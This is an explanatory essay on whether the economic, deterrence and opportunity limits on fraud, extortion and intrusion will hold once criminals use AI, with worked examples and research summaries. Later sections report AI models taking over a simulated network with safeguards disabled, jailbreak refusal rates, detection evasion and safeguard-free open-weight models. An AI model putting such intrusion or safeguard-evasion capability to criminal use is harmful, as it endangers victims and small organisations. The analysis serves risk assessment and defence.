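# Whether the ordinary limits on crime will contain criminals who use AI

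## How crime is limited without AI

AI-enabled crime is crime that a person uses an AI system to plan, carry out or profit from. The system may be a chatbot that drafts a letter, a program that imitates a voice, or an AI agent, which is a language model connected to tools so that it can take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. The offences considered here are mainly fraud, extortion and intrusion into computer systems. The most extreme is mass violence, such as an attack with a biological weapon, which is very rare but could do far more harm than any fraud. In every case a person intends the crime. An AI system that breaks rules without anyone wanting it to is a separate problem.

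People disagree about how much AI will add to such crime. Some expect the limits that have always held offenders back to keep working, others expect AI to remove them, and a third group expects them to fail only for rare and very severe crimes. Each position depends on an explanation of why there isn't already far more crime. Economists and criminologists have proposed several, most of which predate the web.

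### The economic model

The economist Becker (1968) assumed in *Crime and Punishment* that people commit an offence when they expect more utility from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. On this account, offenders have ordinary motives and differ from other people in what they stand to gain and lose. In the Nobel lecture *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, Becker (1992) traced the idea to running late for a student's oral examination, weighing the price of a car park against the size and likelihood of a fine, and parking illegally on the street.

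Let Y be what the offence brings in, including any satisfaction it gives, p the chance of conviction, and f the punishment expressed as a sum of money. The expected utility of the offence is

pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y).

A risk-neutral person cares only about the average outcome, so the expression shrinks to Y − pf. Ehrlich (1996), in *Crime, Punishment, and the Market for Offenses*, split the sum further. For a risk-neutral offender, crime pays when

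g − c − w − pf > 0,

where g is the gross gain, c the direct cost of the attempt, and w the lawful income given up to make it.

In an invented example, a person is considering spending a month on online fraud. The fraud would bring in $4,000 and cost $1,200 in tools and paid help. A lawful job would pay $2,000 for the same month. The chance of conviction is 2 per cent, and the person would pay $50,000 to avoid the sentence, so the expected punishment is $1,000. The net return from fraud is $4,000 − $1,200 − $2,000 − $1,000, or −$200, so the person stays in the lawful job.

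| Term | Example | How AI could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Gain (g) | $4,000 | Up, if the offender reaches or persuades more victims; down, if more offenders compete for the same victims |
| Cost of the attempt (c) | $1,200 | Down, if software replaces paid help; up, if victims and banks defend themselves better |
| Lawful income forgone (w) | $2,000 | Down, if the fraud takes fewer hours; it also moves with wages in lawful work |
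| Chance of punishment (p) | 2% | Down, if AI helps offenders hide; up, if it helps investigators |
| Severity (f) | $50,000 | No direct effect; legislatures and courts set it |

If AI halves the hours the crime takes, the person can keep a part-time job and gives up only $1,000 in wages, so the return rises to $800. If the police then use AI to double the chance of conviction to 4 per cent, the return falls back to minus $200. Nothing in the model implies that one change will be larger than the other.

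A chance of 2 per cent is not unusually low for ordinary crime. Ehrlich's figures for the United States in 1991 show fewer than one admission to state prison for every hundred serious offences known to the police. The figure was one in a hundred for burglary and one in five hundred for larceny. Fear of prison is therefore very unlikely to be the only reason most people do not steal.

Ehrlich handled this by treating distaste for crime as a threshold, the minimum return each person requires before breaking the law. If the return is $800, someone who requires $500 will commit the crime, but someone who requires $1,500 will not. Total crime therefore responds to incentives even if experienced offenders ignore them, because any change in the return moves some people across their thresholds. A tool that doesn't help experienced fraudsters could still increase fraud by drawing in newcomers. The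 number of people close to their thresholds has to come from data, because the formula doesn't provide it.

Growth in crime also limits further growth. Ehrlich argued that people spend more on protection as their risk of victimisation rises, which raises offenders' costs. Good targets are also limited, so additional offenders are left with poorer ones. Eventually crime reaches saturation, where more attempts bring little extra income.

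A rational government tolerates some crime because the police and courts needed to prevent it would cost more than the harm it does. Becker added together the net harm from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them, then looked for the probability of conviction (p) and the severity of punishment (f) that make the total smallest. He also noted that technologies such as fingerprinting, wiretapping and computer control make a given amount of police work cheaper. AI could do the same.

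The model fits some offences better than others. Where a crime brings no material gain, as with mass violence, Ehrlich's net return is negative, and its size is the loss the offender accepts to commit the act. A smaller loss should lead to more mass violence, but an attacker who expects to die has little reason to weigh a prison sentence. Even for ordinary crime, MacLeod and Rivera, who work in the tradition of Becker and Ehrlich, found that how strongly individuals respond to deterrence varies considerably with context.

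### Certainty and severity

Deterrence is the prevention of crime by the prospect of being caught and punished. A risk-neutral offender considers only the expected penalty, which is the chance of being punished multiplied by the size of the penalty. He would treat a 2 per cent chance of losing $50,000 the same as a 1 per cent chance of losing $100,000, because the expected loss is $1,000 in both cases. Real offenders do not treat the two alike. In *Deterrence*, a review of the research, the criminologist Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters more effectively than the severity of the punishment.

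The studies that Nagin found most convincing show that long sentences add little deterrence. Helland and Tabarrok examined California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious conviction can bring 25 years or more in prison. People with two strikes had arrest rates about 20 per cent lower than comparable people with one, but the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the avoided crime was worth. In Florida, Lee and McCrary found almost no sudden drop in offending at 18, when adult courts take over. Punishment becomes more likely and more severe at that age, but arrest does not become more likely, so the result fits Nagin's narrower claim about apprehension. By contrast, a randomised trial by Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski found that the near-certain prospect of even a short spell in jail gave people a strong incentive to pay overdue fines.

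NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of Nagin's earlier work by the research arm of the US Department of Justice, adds that the severity of punishment deters less than its certainty partly because offenders know little about the penalties for particular crimes. Becker showed mathematically that if people respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of punishment, they like risk, at least over the range of punishments they face. Nagin points instead to the effects of arrest itself, which can bring censure from family and friends and the loss of a job or social standing, whatever sentence a court later passes.

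None of these studies concerned online fraud, and much of the research on policing deals with officers whom a would-be offender can see. An offender who works online from another country may see no police to remind them of the risk of arrest. Even so, based on the general finding, if AI changes the chance that the police identify and arrest someone, that change should matter more than any change in sentencing.

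### Opportunity

A person willing to commit a crime may never get the opportunity. According to the routine activity theory that Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed in 1979, a crime requires a motivated offender and a suitable target to meet where no capable guardian is present. A guardian is anyone or anything able to prevent the act. In a telephone fraud, it might be a bank clerk who questions a large transfer, or the victim's daughter who is in the room during the call.

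The theory explains how crime can rise or fall while people's motives stay the same. When daily life moves online, for example, more offenders can reach more targets, and the guardians who protected those targets offline may be absent. AI could extend offenders' reach further. It could also act as a guardian, for example by blocking a fraudulent message before anyone reads it. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) has since applied the theory to AI agents themselves.

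### The steps of a crime

Both theories treat an offence as a single event, but most profitable crimes are a series of tasks. Cornish's *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* describes these tasks using the idea of a script, borrowed from cognitive science. People know how to behave in a restaurant because they remember a script: enter, order, eat, pay, leave. A crime script is the sequence of steps an offence requires, from preparation to spending the proceeds. In Cornish's example, professional car thieves steal a car, conceal and disguise it, then market and dispose of it. Early steps make later ones possible, so a failure at any step can stop the crime, and someone might intervene at each one.

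The month of fraud in the worked example also follows a script. The offender sends 10,000 messages in the name of a company that the recipients trust. Fifty people reply, and after some conversation five of them agree to pay $1,000 each. One bank stops its customer's payment. The other four payments reach the account of a money mule, a person who receives stolen money and passes it on. The mule keeps $800 and forwards the rest to the offender. This last step, which turns stolen data, access or transfers into spendable money, is called the cash-out. The mule's share and another $400 for tools make up the $1,200 of direct costs.

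Now suppose the offender has time for only fifty conversations a month. Sending twice as many messages would not raise income, because conversation is the bottleneck, the step that limits the output of the whole operation. If software held the conversations, income would grow until something else ran short, perhaps mule accounts. An estimate of how much AI helps with one task is therefore a poor guide to how much it would increase the offender's income.

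The steps in a crime, known as its script, also differ between offences. An extortionist has to make a threat credible and then collect the money, while a network intruder may sell access and leave the remaining steps to the buyer. Mass violence does not require the offender to collect any money.

Few online offenders perform every step themselves. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how this came about. In the 1980s, a small number of skilled enthusiasts built their own tools and used them to break into systems. In the 1990s, larger communities formed in which beginners used tools that others had made. Customers struggled to operate the tools they bought, and sellers found it more profitable to sell the tool and the help together as a service. This became cybercrime-as-a-service, a market in which specialists sell or rent out each step of an online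 crime. Buyers need much less technical skill, but a good deal of dull work remains, and Hughes and colleagues name administration, customer management and cashing out as key barriers to growth.

Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, measured this division of labour on Dread, a large dark-web discussion forum. They sorted nine fraud-related communities into six stages, from technical capability to the extraction of money, and traced 50,761 accounts across them. About 72 per cent of accounts appeared in only one stage. The 8.8 per cent active in three or more stages wrote nearly half of all the posts and comments. These figures probably overstate specialisation, since most accounts posted briefly and did not return, and an account with a single post can appear in only one stage. They also measure discussion of fraud rather than fraud itself. Still, they are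 consistent with a trade in which a few well-connected people link many others who each have a narrow role.

### Three kinds of limit

The limits in these accounts come from different places, and AI could affect one kind while leaving another alone.

Some limits on crime come from the difficulty of committing it, and would exist even if no one were trying to stop offenders. Offenders lack skill or time, have to find and pay partners, compete with one another, and run out of good victims.

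Institutions also limit crime by making it harder, riskier or less rewarding. Police and courts do this, and so do banks when they freeze transfers and online platforms when they close accounts. AI companies now do it too through safeguards, which are measures to make a model refuse harmful requests or to detect and ban the people who make them.

Social limits on crime work through conscience, family, employment and reputation. The economic model represents them as Ehrlich's threshold, and Nagin describes them as the shame and loss that follow an arrest. Becker accepted that many people would not commit a crime even if it were profitable and sure to go undetected.

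All three kinds appear in a study of romance fraud in Ghana, in which offenders feign love online to obtain money. *A crime script perspective on mapping the entry, continuation, and exit pathways* (Abubakari, Lazarus and Oseh-Ovarah, 2026) draws on court files and on interviews with active and former offenders. Offenders commonly quit because of falling returns, police pressure or moral conflict. Such interviews cannot show how much each reason matters, and they miss everyone whom the same considerations kept from starting. The study also shows that social ties can encourage the fraud. Some offenders use the proceeds to support their families, and some of their neighbours regard the fraud as a means of survival or as redress for colonial injustice.

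## The case that the old limits still hold

People who think the old limits still hold expect criminals to use AI as many small businesses do, to save time on tasks that were never the main obstacle, while the other limits on crime stay in place. Hughes and colleagues make the fullest case for this view. They study people who trade and swap advice on open cybercrime forums, not organised crime groups or hackers who work for states. They describe this underground as an economy of small technology start-ups, where a new tool matters only once somebody can run a profitable business with it.

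The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* tells industry "don't panic yet". According to the university, the nearer threat is that businesses and ordinary people are taking up AI products with weak security, which criminals could attack without much work or expertise. The reassurance covers what criminals do with AI, not every way in which AI could lead to more crime.

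### Six stages of a criminal start-up

*Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) compares new kinds of cybercrime to start-ups. Certain preconditions must be in place before a new kind of cybercrime can emerge, and offenders then have to overcome barriers to entry. Those who succeed look for ways to scale up, run into bottlenecks, and rely on defenders being weak or absent. Saturation eventually limits how far the crime can grow.

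Ransomware is extortion in which an offender locks a victim's files and demands payment to release them. It requires victims who depend on networked computers, systems that an outsider can break into, and a way for victims to pay a stranger, which cryptocurrency provides. Vulnerable systems are plentiful, since almost every system is insecure at some level, as *A “sophisticated attack”?* (Collier and Clayton, 2022) points out.

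Offenders used to need the technical skill to write malicious software. Specialists now rent it out, along with a dashboard for following the attack and storage for stolen files. The customer still has to get the software onto the victim's machines, set a price, collect the money and launder it.

Renting out ransomware also lets criminals scale up, because one group of developers can serve many customers. Gangs that once extorted private individuals also grew by turning to companies. Collecting the money is a bottleneck, though. Many victims struggled to use Bitcoin, so some gangs set up customer service operations to help them pay. Each extra victim also means another negotiation and another sum to launder.

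Defenders have had some success. A company with good backups can restore its files without paying a ransom, but gangs responded by copying the data first and threatening to publish it. Many victims did not have good backups at all. In 2011 the British government estimated that at least 80 per cent of successful attacks exploited weaknesses that simple good practice would have avoided, and Collier and Clayton saw little evidence of overall improvement over the next decade.

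As for saturation, gangs compete for the same infected machines, servers and payment services. Hughes and colleagues expect this competition to intensify if automation lets every gang work faster.

An AI system that writes ransomware for anyone who asks would lower a barrier that the rental market has already lowered, but criminals would still have to negotiate ransoms, launder the money and compete with one another. Hughes and colleagues expect the same pattern across most cybercrime. But the six stages only sort the obstacles and don't measure how large each one is. Ransomware also became a serious problem largely because gangs reorganised an existing crime. If AI made that kind of reorganisation easier, it could matter a great deal without producing any new form of attack.

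### Why criminals innovate slowly

A criminal start-up has to fund every experiment from its own takings, while a lawful one can lose money for years if investors pay the bills. Anderson and colleagues, writing on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, compared this to running "a tech startup with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". An offender who clears $800 a month would be staking five months' income on a $4,000 AI system, and couldn't go to court if the seller vanished.

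Hughes and colleagues add several other pressures. Rivals prey on new criminal ventures, and nothing protects a promising idea until it becomes profitable. Information about what works spreads poorly. Arrests remove some capable people, and well-paid jobs in the lawful technology industry attract others. Most experiments therefore fail before they grow, and the few that succeed take a long time to mature.

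Criminals also have little reason to take the risk while old methods work. In 2015 a group of British teenagers stole customer records from the internet provider TalkTalk with a technique that Collier and Clayton note was older than the teenagers. Kits for building fake login pages have barely changed in fifteen years. Collier and Clayton also describe a 17-year-old in Lincolnshire who set up a false version of a gift-voucher website in April 2020 and made £6,000 in a week. Police later found that he owned 197 PayPal accounts, which had received £323,000 in total. Collier and Clayton call the fraud run-of-the-mill and think only the successful prosecution set it apart, though the police and the judge both called it sophisticated. An AI system could have built the website for him, but other parts of the fraud were harder.

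These cases are hand-picked, but they fit a broader pattern. Collier and Clayton argue that new types of attack come from academics, security companies and governments, and very rarely from criminals. Many of these discoveries are never used outside the laboratory. For example, criminals have never made much use of Rowhammer, a well-known way of corrupting a computer's memory. Hughes and colleagues discount laboratory demonstrations of AI-assisted hacking for the same reason: skilled researchers with good equipment can do things that would not be profitable for criminals on a forum.

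The pattern of slow adoption has exceptions, because how quickly criminals adopt something new depends on how easy it is to use. When researchers disclose an easily exploited flaw in widely used software, mass attacks can begin within hours. This happened in 2021 with Log4Shell, a flaw in a common piece of logging software.

*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) explains slow adoption with Everett Rogers's theory from the 1960s. People take up an innovation sooner if they can see its advantage, fit it into their habits, understand it, try it out and watch it work for others. Several of these are hard for cybercriminals, who trust one another little, divide their work among specialists, run projects that soon break up, and have to give up some efficiency to stay hidden. Dupont and colleagues read 163 forum conversations about AI from the first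 seven months of 2025 and found plenty of curiosity, but also doubts about whether the tools worked, what they would do to existing businesses, and whether they were safe to use. The team chose these conversations for relevance from more than 12,000 search results, so the sample shows how offenders reasoned about AI, not how many used it.

Rogers's theory is less reassuring than it first seems. He classes the first 16 per cent of eventual users as innovators and early adopters, and the next 34 per cent follow once they have seen the technology work. Adoption plotted over time makes an S-shaped curve, flat at first and then steep, so a technology that is about to spread can look like one that will fail while the curve is still flat. Dupont also predicts, in Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, that scam operations will profit from AI sooner and more systematically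 than people who write malicious software.

### Why newcomers need company

A chatbot can explain how a crime works to someone who has never met a criminal. This would bring many more beginners into crime if they lacked only instructions, but criminologists have long thought that they need more. According to social learning theory, people become more likely to offend when they spend time with offenders, adopt their view that offending is acceptable, and come to expect more reward than punishment. Much of this learning is imitation.

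A beginner on a forum can find partners, build a reputation and learn which sellers cheat. Hughes and colleagues argue that beginners value the friendships and the hacker identity as much as the knowledge, so an AI tutor replaces only part of what a forum gives them. One user, annoyed by machine-written posts, wrote that they came to the forum for human interaction.

That is good evidence about people who use forums, but someone who learned fraud alone from a chatbot would have no reason to post there. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their data miss offenders who communicate only in private. The argument also fits aspiring hackers better than people who only want money. Hughes and colleagues describe fraud forums where members talk mostly about sales, advertising and get-rich-quick schemes, and hardly at all about how to hack.

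### A gang in a box, or business as usual

Hughes and colleagues describe two futures at opposite ends of the range they consider plausible. They named the more disruptive one the "Stand-Alone Complex", after a science-fiction series in which waves of crime seem to come from nowhere. In this future, AI agents would do most of the work that specialists now sell to one another, and one person could buy or run the equivalent of a whole gang. Cybercrime would change as much as it did when services replaced home-made tools.

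Crime would have limits even in this future. Makeshift systems break, police and technology companies respond, and somebody has to keep repairing and adjusting the software. Gangs in boxes would also compete with one another for machines, hosting and customers. Hughes and colleagues offer the scenario as a way to look for early signs, not as a prediction.

They call the milder future "Vibercrime", after "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and having an AI write it. In this future, skilled offenders work somewhat faster, though checking the code takes up some of the time they save. One programmer can maintain projects for several groups. Beginners flood the market with fragile products they do not understand and cannot repair. Criminals still make money in the same ways.

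Hughes and colleagues say that Vibercrime, in which criminals adopt AI piecemeal, could also sharply cut the number of staff needed to start and expand a criminal business. A gang of two has fewer wages to pay than a gang of ten, and fewer members who might steal from it or talk to the police. If the cut in staff were large enough, Vibercrime could end up close to a gang in a box.

By mid-2026 Hughes and colleagues saw elements of both futures on the forums, but no major change in how the hacking side of the trade was organised. They suspect that AI may affect cybercrime most through job losses, if these push skilled programmers towards fraud. In the economic model, job losses reduce the lawful income a person gives up to commit a crime, which could increase crime even if AI were useless to criminals.

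### The missing crime wave of 2025

In May 2025 Malcolm Murray, who later worked on models of AI risk, published an essay asking where all the AI-enabled cybercrime was. Exaggerated reports were one reason people expected a lot of it. Dupont and colleagues cite a 2025 report from MIT's Sloan School of Management that 80 per cent of ransomware used AI, which experienced security professionals quickly debunked. Collier and Clayton explain why people welcome such claims. Attackers want to look clever, victims want to look unlucky rather than careless, security companies have products to sell, and police forces have unsolved cases to explain.

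The expected wave of AI-enabled crime did not appear partly because of weaknesses in the AI systems of the time. Hughes and colleagues point to an experiment in which early-2025 tools made software developers 19 per cent slower, although they had expected to work faster. Forum users similarly complained that only someone who could already program would notice the AI's mistakes. These explanations weaken as the systems improve. Coding with AI became common on the forums from January 2026, around the time Anthropic released updated versions of its Claude models, although skilled users still got the most from it.

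Other reasons did not depend on how good the AI systems were. Even with a better model in 2025, offenders would have lacked investors, honest business partners and a larger supply of victims. Unfamiliarity is a separate kind of reason, because it fades as people see a tool work for others, even if the tool does not change.

### Whether the cheap steps were the scarce ones

The whole view depends on the premise that the steps AI makes cheap were not the scarce ones. Let s be the share of a group's working time that AI takes over completely. If nothing but working time limits the group, the same people can then commit

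1/(1 − s)

times as many crimes as before. Suppose a group spends 10 per cent of its time writing code and messages, and the rest on dealing with victims, looking after accounts and servers, and moving money. If AI does all the writing, output rises by a factor of 1/0.9, or about 11 per cent. If AI also does half of everything else, s is 0.55 and output more than doubles. At 0.9 it rises tenfold, unless victims or bank accounts run out first.

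Collier and Clayton's account supports a low value of s, at least for AI that mainly writes code. They describe the people who do most of the direct harm as entrepreneurs who buy their tools and succeed through persistence and business sense, and seldom through technical skill. Sundriyal and colleagues found that AI had spread quickly through knowledge-sharing communities on the dark-web forum Dread, but had hardly touched those focused on carrying out frauds and extracting the money. That fits the premise, but it could mean either that AI is of little use in the later steps or that offenders have not yet worked out how to use it there.

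The most serious objection is that AI could do much of the dull work, from administration to cashing out, that Hughes and colleagues themselves see as holding criminal businesses back. *Crime is boring* (Collier and colleagues, 2020) describes an industry that hands its tedious maintenance jobs to poorly paid contractors. Much of this is office work, which companies are building AI agents to do. Collier and Clayton observed, months before ChatGPT appeared, that few providers of criminal infrastructure could automate their routine tasks, and that those who could gained "a huge advantage" over their rivals. A capable agent would make that advantage available to anyone who could pay for the agent and get past its safeguards.

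Slow criminal innovation is a weak defence against this, because lawful companies would develop the agents, pay for that work and figure out how to run a business with them. Criminals have always been good at adapting products that others have perfected. Hughes and colleagues accept much of this. They think new criminal markets are likely to appear once ordinary businesses successfully automate their work with agents, and in the first half of 2026 they already saw forum users giving agents some of the dull administrative jobs.

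Criminals may find cashing out harder to delegate to AI agents than other tasks. Keeping records and answering messages mostly take time, which an agent can supply. Moving stolen money also requires accounts that banks haven't closed, and an offender with a hundred agents still has to find them.

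## The case that AI removes the limits

People who expect AI to remove the limits on crime think most of those limits come from a shortage of labour. Somebody has to write the messages, hold the conversations, break into the network and stay awake for the victim's reply, and an AI agent could do all of this for very little money. CivAI's *AI is Changing the Economics of Cybercrime* (2026) argues that AI makes cybercrime faster, easier and cheaper, and that attackers may start to give ordinary people the attention they once kept for the very rich.

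### Which friction has to give way

A crime can become easier to commit without becoming much more common. In *Why Aren't Things Worse?*, the security writer Miessler (2026) asked which frictions keep harm from scaling, and what would happen if AI made a complex cybercrime operation 50, 80 or 95 per cent less difficult to run. Miessler was drawing on the theory of constraints, a management approach that looks for the step that limits a whole process.

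Whether the limits hold depends on which steps AI makes easier. The fraudster described earlier has time for 50 conversations a month and persuades one person in ten to pay. In this example, the mule accounts can receive only eight payments before the banks close them. The table shows what happens if AI cuts only the work of conversation.

| Cut in the work of conversation | Conversations a month | Victims who agree to pay | Payments received |
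|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 100 | 10 | 8 |
| 80% | 250 | 25 | 8 |
| 95% | 1,000 | 100 | 8 |

The first cut raises income by 60 per cent and the later ones add nothing. If AI also made accounts twenty times easier to obtain, the fraudster could collect all 100 payments. Anyone arguing that AI removes the limits therefore has to show not only that it is useful to criminals, but that it loosens the step that limits them now and that the next step will not stop them soon afterwards.

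Miessler also asks what would happen if AI made crimes harder to trace just as companies stopped hiring junior developers. In the economic model, the chance of punishment and the lawful income a criminal gives up would both fall, along with the cost of the attempt. Together, these changes could make an unprofitable crime profitable, even if each was too small to do so alone.

### The cost of an unpromising target

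Some fraudulent emails tell a story about West African riches that most readers find comical. Herley's *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012) argues that the absurdity helps the sender. Sending emails takes little effort, but every reply starts a conversation that takes time, and a plausible story would attract many people who back out before paying. A far-fetched story puts off everybody except the most gullible, who are the people the sender wants.

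The trade-off is easy to write down. Let d be the share of viable victims in a group, meaning people who would pay if an offender worked on them. Let G be the gain from each viable victim, and C the cost of working on someone who never pays. Pursuing the whole group is profitable when

dG − (1 − d)C > 0, or d > C/(G + C).

If a criminal gains $2,000 from each success and each failure costs $20 of somebody's time, about one person in a hundred has to be a viable target for the crime to break even. If software can handle each failure for 20 cents, one in ten thousand is enough.

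Suppose that 500 people in a population of a million are viable targets, and that an offender could take $1 million from them in total. At $20 per failed attempt, finding them would cost almost $20 million, and that expense is their only protection. At 20 cents, the same search would cost about $200,000 and leave a profit of about $800,000.

In Herley's fuller model, the offender uses imperfect clues to decide whom to pursue, and scarcity of victims becomes even more of a problem. A tenfold fall in their density can cut the number the offender finds a thousandfold. When victims are very rare, the offender cannot find enough of them without good clues, and cannot learn which clues are good without finding many victims. If each attempt took little money or effort, the offender could learn which clues are good from thousands of failures.

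Organised fraud seems to be limited by labour. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 people who had worked in romance-baiting operations, many of them trafficked into the job. Staff befriend victims online for weeks or months, and managers then draw the victims into fake investments. Because the friendship takes so much labour, the operators screen people early for wealth and for traits such as loneliness. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the staff worked on finding victims and winning their trust.

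The calculation's main weakness is that it changes only C. Other offenders can buy the same software and will go after the same 500 people, some of whom will become wary after the first loss. The gain G also has to cover the cost of receiving and laundering each payment. In the Myanmar division, the other 13 per cent of staff handled the final theft, the laundering and the management, and they would become the bottleneck if AI produced many more trusting victims. Cheaper attempts therefore increase the number of people worth approaching by much more than the number an operation can rob.

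### Many crude attacks or a few tailored ones

Attackers have usually had to choose between reaching many people and tailoring the attack to each one. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage and colleagues (2018) illustrated this with phishing, in which an attacker poses as someone trustworthy to get information or money. Generic phishing rarely succeeds with any one person but is profitable because it reaches so many. Spear phishing, which tailors the message to its recipient, works better, but someone has to pick the target, research their contacts and write a plausible message. Brundage and colleagues predicted that AI would make such trade-offs "less acute", so that attacks would become both more effective and more frequent.

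Seven years later Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, set out the economics in a simple formula:

value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of developing it.

High development costs push attackers to target large numbers of victims, too many to study closely. Ransomware suits this approach because nearly everybody wants their files back. An AI system could read each victim's files and tailor the demand to that person. Cheaper development would also expose software that attackers now ignore. Attacking a program with 10,000 users costs less than attacking one with 10 million, but nowhere near a thousand times less, so it has rarely been worthwhile.

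Carlini and colleagues ran several AI models over half a million emails from the failed energy company Enron to test how well the models could pick out valuable material. One model found more than 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional tool, and raised fewer false alarms. But it cost $60 to $100 to process the archive, compared with $1.50 for the conventional tool. Some of the attacks they studied were still too expensive to use widely in May 2025, and their argument relied on prices continuing to fall.

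*Ransomware 3.0* (August 2025) put the price of one complete run of a laboratory prototype at about 70 cents. Gangs at the time favoured large organisations, and the average payout exceeded $2 million. At that price, much smaller victims become worth attacking, at least in theory. But the figure covers only the use of the AI model, not the work of collecting the ransoms.

The benefit of tailoring is harder to estimate than its cost. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding et al., 2024) tested AI-written messages on people and concluded that automation nearly always beats traditional phishing once the attacker has recovered the setup cost. CivAI reports that 54 per cent of recipients in the study clicked the link in an AI-assisted message, the same rate as for messages written by human experts, compared with 12 per cent for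 a generic message.

Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect in *Engineered Persuasion*. They asked 180 working Americans to rate AI-written phishing emails that used four levels of information about the reader's job. Each extra level made the emails seem only 2.4 points more convincing on a 100-point scale. The odds that a reader would choose to click rose by 28 per cent per level, so they roughly doubled from the least to the most personal emails. Wrong or vague details made people suspicious.

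The two results conflict less than they seem to. Even the least personal email in the 2026 survey named the reader's workplace, so the baseline already included some of the benefit of tailoring. The readers also knew that every email was fake and had supplied the personal details themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to find them and might get them wrong. In a separate test, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people found AI-written emails less suspicious the more personal they seemed, but this was a correlation across 35 emails, so the personal details may not have been the cause.

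When tailoring a message costs almost nothing, even a small gain can make it worthwhile. If a tailored message persuades one more person in a thousand to pay $2,000, it earns the fraudster an extra $2 per recipient, far more than it costs to write. The gain may not last, though. People trust a message that mentions their job and a colleague partly because strangers seldom know these details, and they will have less reason to trust it once every fraudster can include them.

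### Skill for hire

Criminals can already rent tools and expertise from specialists, but each specialist can serve only a limited number of customers. If an AI model has the same expertise, any number of people can use the model at once, without finding a specialist or winning their trust.

The strongest evidence that models now have this skill comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a trial on its hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months on the network with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike earlier AISI networks, Zero Energy had no deliberate weakness for a model to find, and it followed many practices that security experts recommend.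 All three models in the trial came from OpenAI.

| Model | Completed runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Besides applying known tools, the newer models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired tools of their own, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests of this kind. No model had completed an AISI simulation of a small and weakly defended network until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did.

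The test conditions were easier than those a criminal would face. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more starting access than AISI had intended. The error makes the result weaker evidence about the first steps of an intrusion, when an outsider has no access.

The missing defenders probably matter more. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that in the company's own tests the model had a success rate of 100 per cent on exercises in attacking networks but only 52 per cent on exercises in evading detection. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51 per cent at evasion, so the newer model was better at breaking in but not noticeably better at staying hidden. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

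Safeguards also keep most of this ability from ordinary customers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, lacks this protection because its maker cannot watch its users or cut them off. In August 2026 The Decoder reported that open-weight models had matched the hacking performance of the leading closed models of four months earlier, at a fraction of the cost. AISI, which had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in 2025, cautioned that the narrower gap does not predict whether open-weight models will match the larger jumps that closed models made in the spring. If a lag of 4 to 10 months persisted, criminals would have an equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards sometime in 2027.

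By late November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. It added that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, and that the tools gave them no ability a typical attacker lacked. For now, these findings support the argument that AI lowers attackers' costs better than the argument that it gives them new skills. They are also what one would expect if the most capable models were still behind safeguards.

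### Attacks that finish before anyone responds

Defenders don't have to keep every intruder out if they can find those who get in and shut down the affected machines in time. This defence fails when an attack takes less time than detection and response combined.

If an attack began at six on a Friday evening and lasted as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, it would end at about 9.24 on Saturday morning. At the speed of the fastest run, it would end before midnight. A bank with security staff on duty all night would have several hours to notice the attack, but at a small manufacturer whose only technician returns on Monday, it would succeed before anyone looked at a screen. Speed therefore threatens small organisations first, and cheaper attacks make those same organisations worth robbing.

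Defenders can use AI as well, but perhaps not as freely. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that this imbalance would probably lead to more attacks. One likely reason for the imbalance is that mistakes do more harm to defenders. An attacker whose agent crashes a victim's server loses one victim, whereas a hospital whose defensive agent wrongly shuts down its patient records suffers the same disruption an attack could cause. The hospital's managers will therefore want a person to approve the decision, which takes time.

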